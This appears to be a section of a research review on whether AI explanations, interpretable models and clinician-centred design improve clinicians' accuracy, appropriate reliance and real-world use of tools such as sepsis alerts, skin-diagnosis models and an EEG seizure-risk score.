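These results concern acceptance, so they don't show that anyone ordered blood more appropriately. The clinical explanation also added text as well as information to the chart, and the text alone may have had an effect. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public reported understanding and trusting another kind of explanation more than SHAP. Much of that difference seemed to come from a preference for text over charts.

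### Skin diagnosis by doctors and lay people

A larger experiment measured accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. The paper is a preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Each person saw 12 images, and the model classified ten of them correctly. Participants received one of four kinds of advice, and the table shows how each kind changed their accuracy in percentage points.

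| Advice | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the model more, whether or not it was right. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the bare prediction would be better overall when the model was right less than about 58% of the time. The best format in such an experiment therefore depends partly on the model's accuracy. The overall differences between formats were not statistically significant, but the larger loss from wrong advice was (p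 = 0.035).

The researchers also asked 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs, without the patient's history. This task was much harder, and without help the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The model's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points when doctors saw the prediction alone and 17.7 when they also saw a written explanation.

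The experiment covered in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article by Zewe, does not show that written explanations made doctors more or less accurate than a prediction alone. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, which is true of the averages, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.268).

Wrong advice hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise. But the doctors were right about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. The expertise explanation has some support, because 320 medical students relied on the model more than the doctors did on the same task.

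However, the researchers' measure of deference can count doctors as deferential even if they didn't follow the advice. It classes participants as deferential if they were right only on images that the model also got right. Each doctor saw only two or three images that the model got wrong, so a doctor who didn't recognise those diseases would meet this definition. This may partly explain why participants classed as deferential had been less accurate before they saw the advice.

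Written explanations helped doctors judge how sure to be. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without any AI.

Participants who made a diagnosis before seeing the model's ended up as accurate as those who saw the model's first. But among doctors with written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the model's diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's, as the surgeons using the massive transfusion app did.

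Explanations have helped specialists in at least one experiment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013), and the gain was unrelated to their experience. An earlier study of this kind of system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found significant increases in trust and confidence but not in accuracy. Both systems explained their predictions in dermatologists' own terms, which may be more helpful than a heat map.

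Results for language models are mixed. In an experiment with radiologists, explanations of the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped them find and correct the model's errors. However, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects. Training may not be enough to prevent false reliance. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* (NEJM Clinician) describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

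### Ten clinicians estimate the age of a foetus

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the ages of foetuses from ultrasound images of their heads. Each clinician looked at 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They had no help in the first stage, saw a model's prediction in the second, and saw both the prediction and an explanation in the third.

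| Average result | No help | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates that agreed with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Seeing the prediction clearly reduced the clinicians' errors. When they also saw the explanation, confidence was the only measure in the table that changed by more than chance could explain. That change may have come from practice, because the stages were always in the same order. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly, from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, but chance could explain this.

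The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would probably have done better by copying its predictions. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, so a design that guarded only against over-reliance would not have addressed the more common mistake.

The effect of explanations also varied widely between clinicians, which the averages don't show. With explanations, two clinicians' average errors fell by 7.1 days, while another's rose by 4.6 days. One clinician, whose error rose by 4.4 days, said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. The clinician whose error rose most had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its answer.

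Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as a clinician's age, experience or opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who later called the explanations helpful tended to have improved, but with only ten participants this is weak evidence. None of the ten was an expert at judging gestational age by eye, because sonographers normally measure the fetal head instead.

### When the explanation exposes a faulty model

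Explanations could be most valuable when a model has learned a faulty pattern, because a clinician might notice it and reject the prediction. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with hospital clinicians in 13 American states. According to HealthDay News (2023), the clinicians read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged the likelihood that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, rating each separately. Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy.

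*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. When explanations accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the small improvement could be due to chance.

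The explanations did reveal the fault, but an explanation can be faithful to the model without helping the person reading it. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to recognise what the highlighted area showed, realise that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and then discount the prediction.

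### Results that concern only trust

*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial of this kind, in which 356 clinicians each gave 21 ratings of their trust in cancer treatment recommendations, for a total of 7,476. In one version, software split each recommendation into separate claims and linked every claim to a guideline so that clinicians could check it.

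The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% with this version. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making the recommendations transparent. More trust is good if nearly all the recommendations are right, but dangerous if many are wrong. These figures do not show whether clinicians became better at distinguishing right recommendations from wrong ones.

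Checking claims against guidelines is a promising way to improve appropriate reliance, because a doctor can test whether the advice is sound without knowing how the model produced it. But the doctor can check only the claims that the software lists, so a recommendation could overlook a patient's failing kidneys even if every listed claim about the drug is correct.

Clinicians' preferences are an even weaker guide to which explanations improve accuracy. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, compared several explanations of a model that predicted death in hospital and strongly preferred written ones. In the skin study, however, written explanations produced the smallest average gain among the doctors. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, health professionals who treat heart disease liked SHAP charts, although one said they didn't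 know what a SHAP value was.

Information about how developers tested a model can have a similar effect. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians this information alongside predictions for fictional myeloma patients. The physicians then rated the model as more reliable, but most could not describe the testing they had just read about. This complicates the seventh requirement from the clinician surveys, because showing users that a model has passed external validation may reassure them without helping them judge the model.

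### The factors that matter across 45 studies

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. It distinguished clinicians' attitudes (such as trust), actions (such as accepting advice) and performance (usually accuracy). Only five studies measured all three.

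| Factor | Attitudes | Acceptance of advice | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Better in 4 studies, worse in 3, no effect in 3 | Raised acceptance of correct advice in 2 studies and of wrong advice in 3 | Better in 5 studies, worse in 2, no effect in 6 |
| Clinical expertise | Experts less favourable in 4 of 5 studies | Experts accepted less in 5 studies, no clear pattern in 5 | Similar gains in 9 studies, larger for non-experts in 6 and for experts in 2 |
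| Wrong advice | Often lowered trust or confidence | Clinicians followed it less often than correct advice | Worse in 9 of 10 studies |
| Existing attitudes to AI | – | Usually predicted acceptance | No study tested this |

The most consistent result for performance is that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate. Explanations do not affect performance as consistently. The study counts weight small and large studies equally, and a study that found no effect may have had too few participants to detect one. Still, the counts do not show that explanations reliably improve decisions.

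Findings on trust conflict less than they seem to, because two of the studies in which explanations lowered trust or understanding had shown clinicians explanations of wrong advice, so the drop was desirable. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust. They also suggest that experts' greater scepticism may be reasonable, since experts have less to gain from a model and more to lose from its mistakes.

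A few findings apply directly to screen design. Explanations of a particular prediction worked better than general descriptions of the model. In one study, showing how certain the model was improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high. In another, clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment, which conflicts with the advice from the skin study. When researchers put clinicians under time pressure, relying on AI offset the loss of accuracy. That matters to a trauma team, though a less accurate model might not have had the same benefit.

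Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical care. Twenty-nine used images or video, and interpreting those may be quite different from weighing a blood pressure against a pulse. In 12 studies, the researchers controlled the advice themselves instead of using a real model.

### Giving clinicians the interpretable model itself

Direct tests of interpretable models are scarce. The card that Green and Mehr based on a logistic regression did not improve doctors' decisions. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared two post-hoc methods with an inherently interpretable Bayesian network, but it recorded only the perceptions of ten clinicians.

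In one randomised study in the review by Jackson and colleagues, neurologists received recommendations with a decision tree, similar cases, or one of several other kinds of explanation. The kind of explanation made no difference to performance, and experts who found the explanations clearer did worse. Because the tree came with a recommendation, the study did not test how well doctors use a tree to reach their own decision.

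The Oxford model is an intermediate case. It is a "prototype" network, a type of model that Rudin's group helped to develop. It makes its prediction by comparing parts of a new image with parts of training images, so the explanation is not post-hoc. But a neural network calculates how similar the parts are, and a clinician cannot follow that calculation. One participant complained that the highlighted areas often bore no relation to the image being assessed.

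The clearest experiment on readable models involved lay people. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked online volunteers to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some volunteers saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of a model with few features could better predict its output, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

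This finding is evidence against the assumption that people will catch a model's errors once they can read its formula. Doctors may catch more errors than the volunteers did, because they know far more about blood pressure than most volunteers know about apartment prices. But they may catch fewer when treating an emergency, a pressure the volunteers did not face.

The finding that wrong advice lowers accuracy probably applies to interpretable models too, because a points score can also be wrong, and a neat sum may make it more convincing. The poor results for heat maps and SHAP charts apply less well, because neither lets a clinician check the calculation as a points score does. If Jabbour's biased model had been a score with a line reading "over 80: add three points for pneumonia", the fault would have been much easier to spot. None of these experiments tested whether clinicians would spot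 such a fault, or whether seeing that a value is missing would lead them to a better decision.

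## Whether meeting clinicians' requirements increases use in hospitals

In the experiments on explanations, researchers showed clinicians the model's advice, but clinicians on a ward can ignore it. A tool that improves decisions in an experiment may therefore change nothing in a hospital, and clinicians may never open a tool they say they like. The evidence falls into five successive levels.

| Step | What researchers measure | Example |
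|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | What clinicians say they want | Most French respondents dismissed an average haemoglobin |
| Intention to use | Whether clinicians say they would use a tool | 77% to 87% of the Utrecht clinicians (17 at most) would use imputation for similar patients |
| Actual use | How often clinicians open a tool or respond to it in real care | Trauma doctors used the ShockMatrix app for 139 of 361 eligible patients |
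| Changed decisions | Whether clinicians order, prescribe or admit differently | A card of probabilities did not improve admissions to coronary care |
| Patient outcomes | Whether patients fare better | Patients on wards with CONCERN had a lower risk of death |

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Adoption, meaning sustained use in real care, belongs to the third step.

### An alert designed with clinicians

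*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues, 2021) is the closest test of whether designing for clinicians increases use, though it did not involve machine learning. It compared two alerts in 28 primary care clinics of an American health system. Both alerts interrupted clinicians who opened the chart of a patient with heart failure who was not on one of the three beta-blockers that guidelines recommend. The alerts covered only patients whose ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) was 40% or less.

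The researchers randomly assigned each clinic to the record vendor's standard alert or to one they had designed with clinicians and patients. The standard alert showed only the latest ejection fraction. The redesigned alert added the patient's last three blood pressures and heart rates, which clinicians need because beta-blockers lower both. It showed abnormal values in red and included guidance on when to be cautious. It also let the clinician prepare an order at a usual starting dose without leaving the screen.

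| Result | Redesigned alert | Standard alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 106, to 87 clinicians about 61 patients | 59, to 31 clinicians about 26 patients |
| Alerts that clinicians engaged with | 66 of 106 (62%) | 17 of 59 (29%) |
| Alerts that led to a recommended prescription | 15 of 106 (14%) | 0 of 59 |

The second row shows what Trinkley and colleagues call "adoption", which includes any response except dismissing the alert outright. Only the standard alert had a dismiss button, so the gap between the alerts is partly due to their different buttons. The prescriptions are stronger evidence because the researchers checked them against patients' charts.

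Some of the extra prescriptions may have come from convenience rather than better information. The easiest way to close the redesigned alert was to accept it, which prepared an order. Two clinicians ordered a beta-blocker this way by accident, and the pharmacy processed both orders, though neither patient collected the drug. The 15 prescriptions in the table exclude these two.

The trial was also small. The researchers had planned for 784 participants but stopped early, when an interim analysis found that the standard alert had led to no prescriptions. They analysed the alerts as if they were independent, although alerts in the same clinic may have similar results. They found no adverse drug events among the patients who received a prescription, but the trial was not designed to show whether those patients lived longer or felt better.

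The two alerts also handled missing information differently. The standard alert required both a diagnosis of heart failure and a heart scan showing the low ejection fraction. The redesigned alert needed only the scan result or a diagnosis that stated the ejection fraction, so it could work without a scan on file, much as MINTY's either-or rules can. The redesigned alert reached 61 of the 397 patients with the condition in its clinics (15%), compared with 26 of 307 (8%) for the standard alert. But other differences between the alerts contributed to this gap. For example, the standard alert skipped some patients who were taking the wrong type of beta-blocker and anyone with an allergy to certain asthma inhalers.

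Most of the 21 clinicians interviewed afterwards preferred the redesigned alert. One said, "It gives me the pieces of information that I would want to know." Another complained that it "vomited on me". Only six of the 15 who had seen the redesigned alert in practice remembered it, and none of the six who had seen the standard alert remembered that one. Their preferences therefore came largely from comparing the two designs during the interview.

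### A bare risk and a recommendation

The nausea model from Utrecht provides evidence about a readable prediction model in live use. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes two studies of it at the same hospital. The model is a logistic regression whose updated version starts at 0.12 and then:

- subtracts 0.017 for each year of age
- adds 0.36 for women
- subtracts 0.50 for current smokers
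- adds 0.60 for a history of motion sickness or nausea after surgery
- adds 0.48 for abdominal or middle ear surgery
- adds 0.35 for an inhaled anaesthetic
- subtracts 1.16 for patients who go home the same day

A 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has no history of nausea and is staying in hospital after abdominal surgery with an inhaled anaesthetic has a predicted risk of 65%. The type of surgery was often missing because staff recorded it only as free text. Counting a missing type as zero would lower her predicted risk to 54%. The software instead estimated the type from other information, such as the surgical department. If 80% of that department's operations were abdominal (an invented figure), her predicted risk would be 63%. The software also estimated missing smoking status and history of nausea.

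In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 79 anaesthesia physicians either to see each patient's predicted risk of nausea and vomiting on screen throughout the operation or to work as usual. The physicians treated more than 12,000 patients over two years. Physicians who saw the predictions gave significantly more drugs to prevent nausea, but their patients were no less likely to feel sick or vomit.

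For the second study, the hospital added a treatment recommendation to the predicted risk and compared the periods before and after the change. Decisions changed more than in the first study, and fewer patients had nausea or vomiting. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* attributes the difference mainly to the recommendation. Physicians had reported in interviews and a survey that turning a percentage into a treatment took effort, and that a recommendation might make it easier.

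But the second study was not randomised. Of its 42 attending physicians, 34 had taken part in the first study and received its results, which may have made them more willing to prescribe. The effects were larger for patients at higher risk, as expected if the tool caused them, but this does not rule out other changes over time as the cause.

The recommendation still met the requirement to leave room for clinical judgement, because doctors could take account of facts the model lacked, such as how much opioid the patient would need or whether a drug might disturb the heart rhythm. A predicted risk alone would have left more of the decision to them. The HIV clinic staff and the users of the ignored sepsis alert also wanted a suggested next step, so clinicians seem to want advice that they are free to reject.

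The software calculated and displayed the risk automatically, so the physicians did not have to choose to use it. The studies therefore measure the effect of seeing a prediction, not whether clinicians would look one up.

### A sepsis alert that clinicians answered

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning alert for sepsis developed at Johns Hopkins, has unusually detailed usage data. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals over two years and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of these alerts, and on 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged. For most other systems, reported response rates are between 6% and 45%, or dedicated staff are needed to handle the alerts.

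Being able to follow the model's calculation was not the main reason clinicians used TREWS. Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals, who had all used the system for at least six months. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked each value against a fixed cut-off. The screen listed the measurements in the model and starred the most important ones, but clinicians had little time to explore them. They did not think understanding the logic in an individual case would change their decision.

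The alert that TREWS replaced is further evidence that readability alone doesn't make clinicians use a tool. It went off if a patient had at least two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ failure, a rule simple enough for a clinician to check by hand. But interviewees found it unreliable, and it kept alerting them to patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One doctor called it "irritating". Interviewees preferred TREWS, though it was more complicated, because it was more reliable and its alerts were better timed. A readable model with the same accuracy might have done as well, but nobody tested one.

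TREWS met several of the other requirements. Clinicians could confirm an alert, dismiss it or pause it until they knew more, and they felt they were still the ones making the diagnosis. Many valued outside evidence, and one emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the department's own. Another said that the system couldn't help with information it didn't have.

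The timing of the alerts may have mattered more than any explanation. After early feedback, the developers delayed each alert until the patient had a sign of organ dysfunction, so that a clinician could verify the problem at the bedside. This seems to conflict with what some interviewees wanted from the Epic Sepsis Model, which was earlier predictions. A warning has to arrive before the doctor has made the diagnosis, but the doctor may not act on it if the patient has no observable signs yet.

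These interviews are less informative about why people reject a tool. All the participants had used TREWS in their daily work and agreed to be interviewed, so clinicians who avoided the system are probably underrepresented. Some of the researchers had helped develop TREWS.

### From use to treatment and survival

Among patients with sepsis, the median time from a TREWS alert to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not answer it. According to HealthDay News, Roy Adams and colleagues studied patient outcomes among 590,736 monitored patients. They analyzed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had identified before antibiotic treatment began. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, reports that deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points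 lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours.

This cohort study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert if a patient lacked the typical symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways. These patients might have been more likely to die even with a prompt response, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this. The comparison also doesn't show how patients would have done without TREWS.

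A randomised trial in Thailand provides stronger evidence that a sepsis alert can change treatment. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. But the trial compared having an alert with not having one, so it does not show which design features made clinicians respond. Only three of the 11 studies in the review, including this trial, measured anything beyond predictive accuracy.

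### Rival explanations for uptake

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 comment, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023 from the Epic Sepsis Model, which the six clinicians in an earlier study ignored. According to the comment, clinicians' involvement in designing TREWS is a major reason why TREWS fared differently, although the two systems also differed in many other ways.

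| | TREWS | Epic Sepsis Model |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Clinicians judged 89% of 31,591 alerts | Staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of alerts in 2023 |
| Accuracy | Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged | 12% of alerts were right in an outside validation |
| Timing | After a sign of organ dysfunction | Often after the doctor's own diagnosis, according to users |
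| Explanation | A list of measurements with the most important starred | A screen of contributing factors that one of six users knew about |
| Introduction | Local champions, teaching and a feedback button | A policy at one hospital that staff must respond to every alert |

The two response rates may not be comparable. The TREWS figure counts patient visits in which someone eventually evaluated an alert, while the Epic alert could go off repeatedly for the same patient. If a patient sets off five alerts and a doctor answers only the last, the response rate is 20% per alert but 100% per patient. Usage figures should therefore specify both what counts as a response and what the denominator is.

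Accuracy, rather than design, could explain the difference in use. If only 12% of alerts are right, a doctor has to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, compared with fewer than three if 38% are right. The Epic model also appears to have learned from doctors' suspicions. The 2026 comment reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% when it used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% when it used data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. A well-designed display could not have made up for this. Both systems could show contributing factors, so offering an explanation cannot by itself account for the difference in use.

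Training and local champions may have mattered too. Before TREWS went live, its team explained the system to clinicians and recruited respected colleagues to support it. The team then ran it in the emergency department for several months before extending it to the wards. Many interviewees said they used it because a colleague or department head had recommended it. They could also question the developers and ask for changes, which is usually part of "design with clinicians". The effect of a better screen is therefore hard to separate from the effect of spending months talking to its users.

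The trial by Trinkley and colleagues controls for some of this. Both alerts came with a one-page handout, ran in the same record system and were for the same treatment. But clinicians helped refine the handout for the redesigned alert, and the number of patients each alert reached depended on its rules as well as its appearance.

Use of TREWS also varied with staff workload and experience. Clinicians were less likely to judge an alert within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. Emergency department staff were about 22% more likely than other staff to judge an alert in that time, and clinicians who had recently answered an alert were also about 22% more likely to. People may use a tool more as they get used to it, but those who liked it from the start would also be more likely to have answered an alert recently.

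Requiring clinicians to respond to a prediction can raise recorded use without making them consider it. The six users of the Epic alert had to respond to it and still ignored its advice. The software logs a click to silence an alert as a response, even if the doctor hasn't read it. Researchers can tell whether doctors considered an alert only by checking what happened next, as Trinkley and colleagues did with prescriptions.

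### A points score in routine brain monitoring

One interpretable score in routine use is 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients from the first hour of an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Its developers built it with RiskSLIM, the scoring algorithm from Rudin's group. The score gives one point for each of the following:

- a previous seizure
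- isolated spikes typical of epilepsy
- certain repeating patterns, such as regular discharges on one side of the brain
- extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns
- most types of repeating pattern if they occur more than twice a second

Brief rhythmic bursts that may be the start of a seizure add two points. If the total is 0, one hour of monitoring is enough; a total of 1 calls for 12 hours and a total of 2 for 24. Everything in the score comes from the recording or the patient's history, so doctors do not have to wait for a laboratory result.

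Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues introduced the score at three hospital campuses in Texas (*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, 2025). From January 2025, specialists could insert a template with the score, seizure risk and recommended monitoring time into their EEG reports. The researchers compared low-risk, seizure-free patients from before the change with those from after it.

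| Score | Average hours before | Average hours after | Recommended hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 (14 patients) | 16.4 (16 patients) | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 (22 patients) | 22.0 (47 patients) | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 (9 patients) | 26.0 (38 patients) | 24 |

Valaparla and colleagues report that monitoring time fell by 22.5%. That figure matches the drop from 28 hours in December, the higher of the two months before the change, to 21.7 hours in February, the lowest of the four months after it. Based on the averages in the table, the time fell by about 15%, from 26.6 to 22.6 hours. Patients had slightly higher scores after the change, and adjusting for this gives a fall of about 19%.

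Doctors followed the recommendations only in part. If they had followed them exactly, the 101 patients after the change would have had about 1,490 hours of monitoring, but they had about 2,280. Patients with a score of 0 were still monitored for an average of 16 hours when one hour was enough. But the number monitored for more than 24 hours fell each month, from 12 in January to none in April, perhaps because doctors were gradually getting used to the score.

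Doctors sometimes had good reasons to monitor patients longer. Many of the low-risk patients with recordings over 24 hours were in intensive care after a cardiac arrest, and their doctors may have wanted to use the EEG to judge the chance of recovery. Others were heavily sedated, which can change the recording in ways the score does not account for.

Valaparla and colleagues measured a change in decisions but did not measure uptake directly, as they do not report what share of EEG reports included the score. The study also had no control group, and the specialists received teaching and repeated reminders. On safety, all 18 patients who had seizures during monitoring after the change had scores above 2. The low-risk patients had no recorded seizures later in their stay, though seizures without visible symptoms can go unnoticed once monitoring stops.

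The score may have helped doctors outside neurology, many of whom have little training in reading an EEG, because it gave them a number with a recommended monitoring duration. This fits the nausea studies, in which decisions changed more once the risk came with a recommendation. Nobody compared 2HELPS2B with a less readable model that gave the same advice, so interpretability alone may not explain its effect on monitoring.

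### What clinicians say about explanations and use

Clinicians' reports about what makes them use a tool are weaker evidence. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025) reviewed 22 studies of what health professionals want, 17 of them qualitative. Participants asked for explanations of individual predictions, often as charts or heat maps. They also wanted tools that were easy to use, worked with the hospital's record system and fitted into their routines. The review calls these practical matters primary conditions for adoption, but its evidence is mostly health professionals' opinions.

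One of the reviewed studies shows why a tool's practical fit can matter more than an explanation. Doctors in rural Chinese clinics had too many patients to document each visit as the software required. Some of its advice also called for equipment or drugs that the clinics did not have, so doctors could not follow it however well it was explained.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, suggest why clinicians request explanations even though TREWS users showed limited interest in them. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care, and concluded that explanations matter most when clinicians are first deciding whether to trust a tool, and less once experience has shown them that it works. This fits the TREWS users, who had had at least six months to see how often the system was right. Explanations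 may also be more useful to junior staff and in complicated cases.

Rahman and colleagues interviewed each participant only once, for 45 to 60 minutes, so they did not observe trust changing over time. Eleven of the 14 participants had used decision support that was not based on AI, and the other three had used no computer-based tools. The conclusion about experience therefore rests on what clinicians expected and on an existing theory of trust.

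The participants also saw two cases in which the model's prediction was right but two explanation methods gave different reasons for it. Most were not troubled by the conflict, and six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. That preference is reasonable if a clinician will examine the patient either way. Because the model was right in both cases, the study cannot show whether conflicting explanations would help anyone notice a wrong prediction.

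Randomised trials can also measure acceptance without measuring use. GutGPT is a language model that explains the output of a separate risk model for bleeding in the upper gut. Chan, You and colleagues (2023) studied it in simulations in *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT*, and Rajashekar, Shin and Pu (2024) describe a randomised trial of decision support with and without the language-model interface. *Impact of artificial intelligence systems for upper gastrointestinal bleeding on clinician trust* (2024) states that the aim was to find out what affects clinicians' acceptance of the technology and whether such an interface could improve it. Randomisation makes the comparison between the two versions fairer, but acceptance in a simulated emergency room is evidence about doctors' intentions and cannot show how often they would use GutGPT on a real shift.

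### Values that arrive after the decision

Clinicians cannot use a prediction if the software lacks the data to make it. Van Es, Haitjema and Guglielmo (2026), in *Practical implementation lessons from the trenches of cardiovascular decision support deployment*, encountered this problem with ARGUS, a machine-learning tool that estimates the chance of coronary artery disease. They worked with cardiologists to map when each decision takes place and found that the prediction had to be ready by the end of the first consultation. Only 26.6% of 9,029 consultations had every required value available by then.

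ARGUS had performed well in research, but some of its inputs can arrive too late for the decision, like the haemoglobin values in the Korean trauma records. The team also found that ARGUS should cover only patients with symptoms, because cardiologists follow different steps for those without. These findings are about whether the tool could be used and do not show whether cardiologists would use it.

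Missing values can also distort usage figures. Suppose ARGUS gave a prediction only when it had every value, and cardiologists looked at 80% of its predictions. Its developers could report 80% use, although cardiologists would have looked at a prediction in only 21% of consultations. Calculating use as a share of all eligible patients would reveal the lower figure.

Imputation, native handling of missing values and missingness-avoiding models could all allow ARGUS to make predictions for more patients, but the studies described above don't show which would lead cardiologists to use it more. On this question, the French and Utrecht surveys provide evidence only about preferences. None of the trials and deployments varied only how software handles missing values and then measured use. The nausea studies come closest because their software filled in missing values during live care, but they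 tested the effect of showing a risk and then of adding a recommendation.
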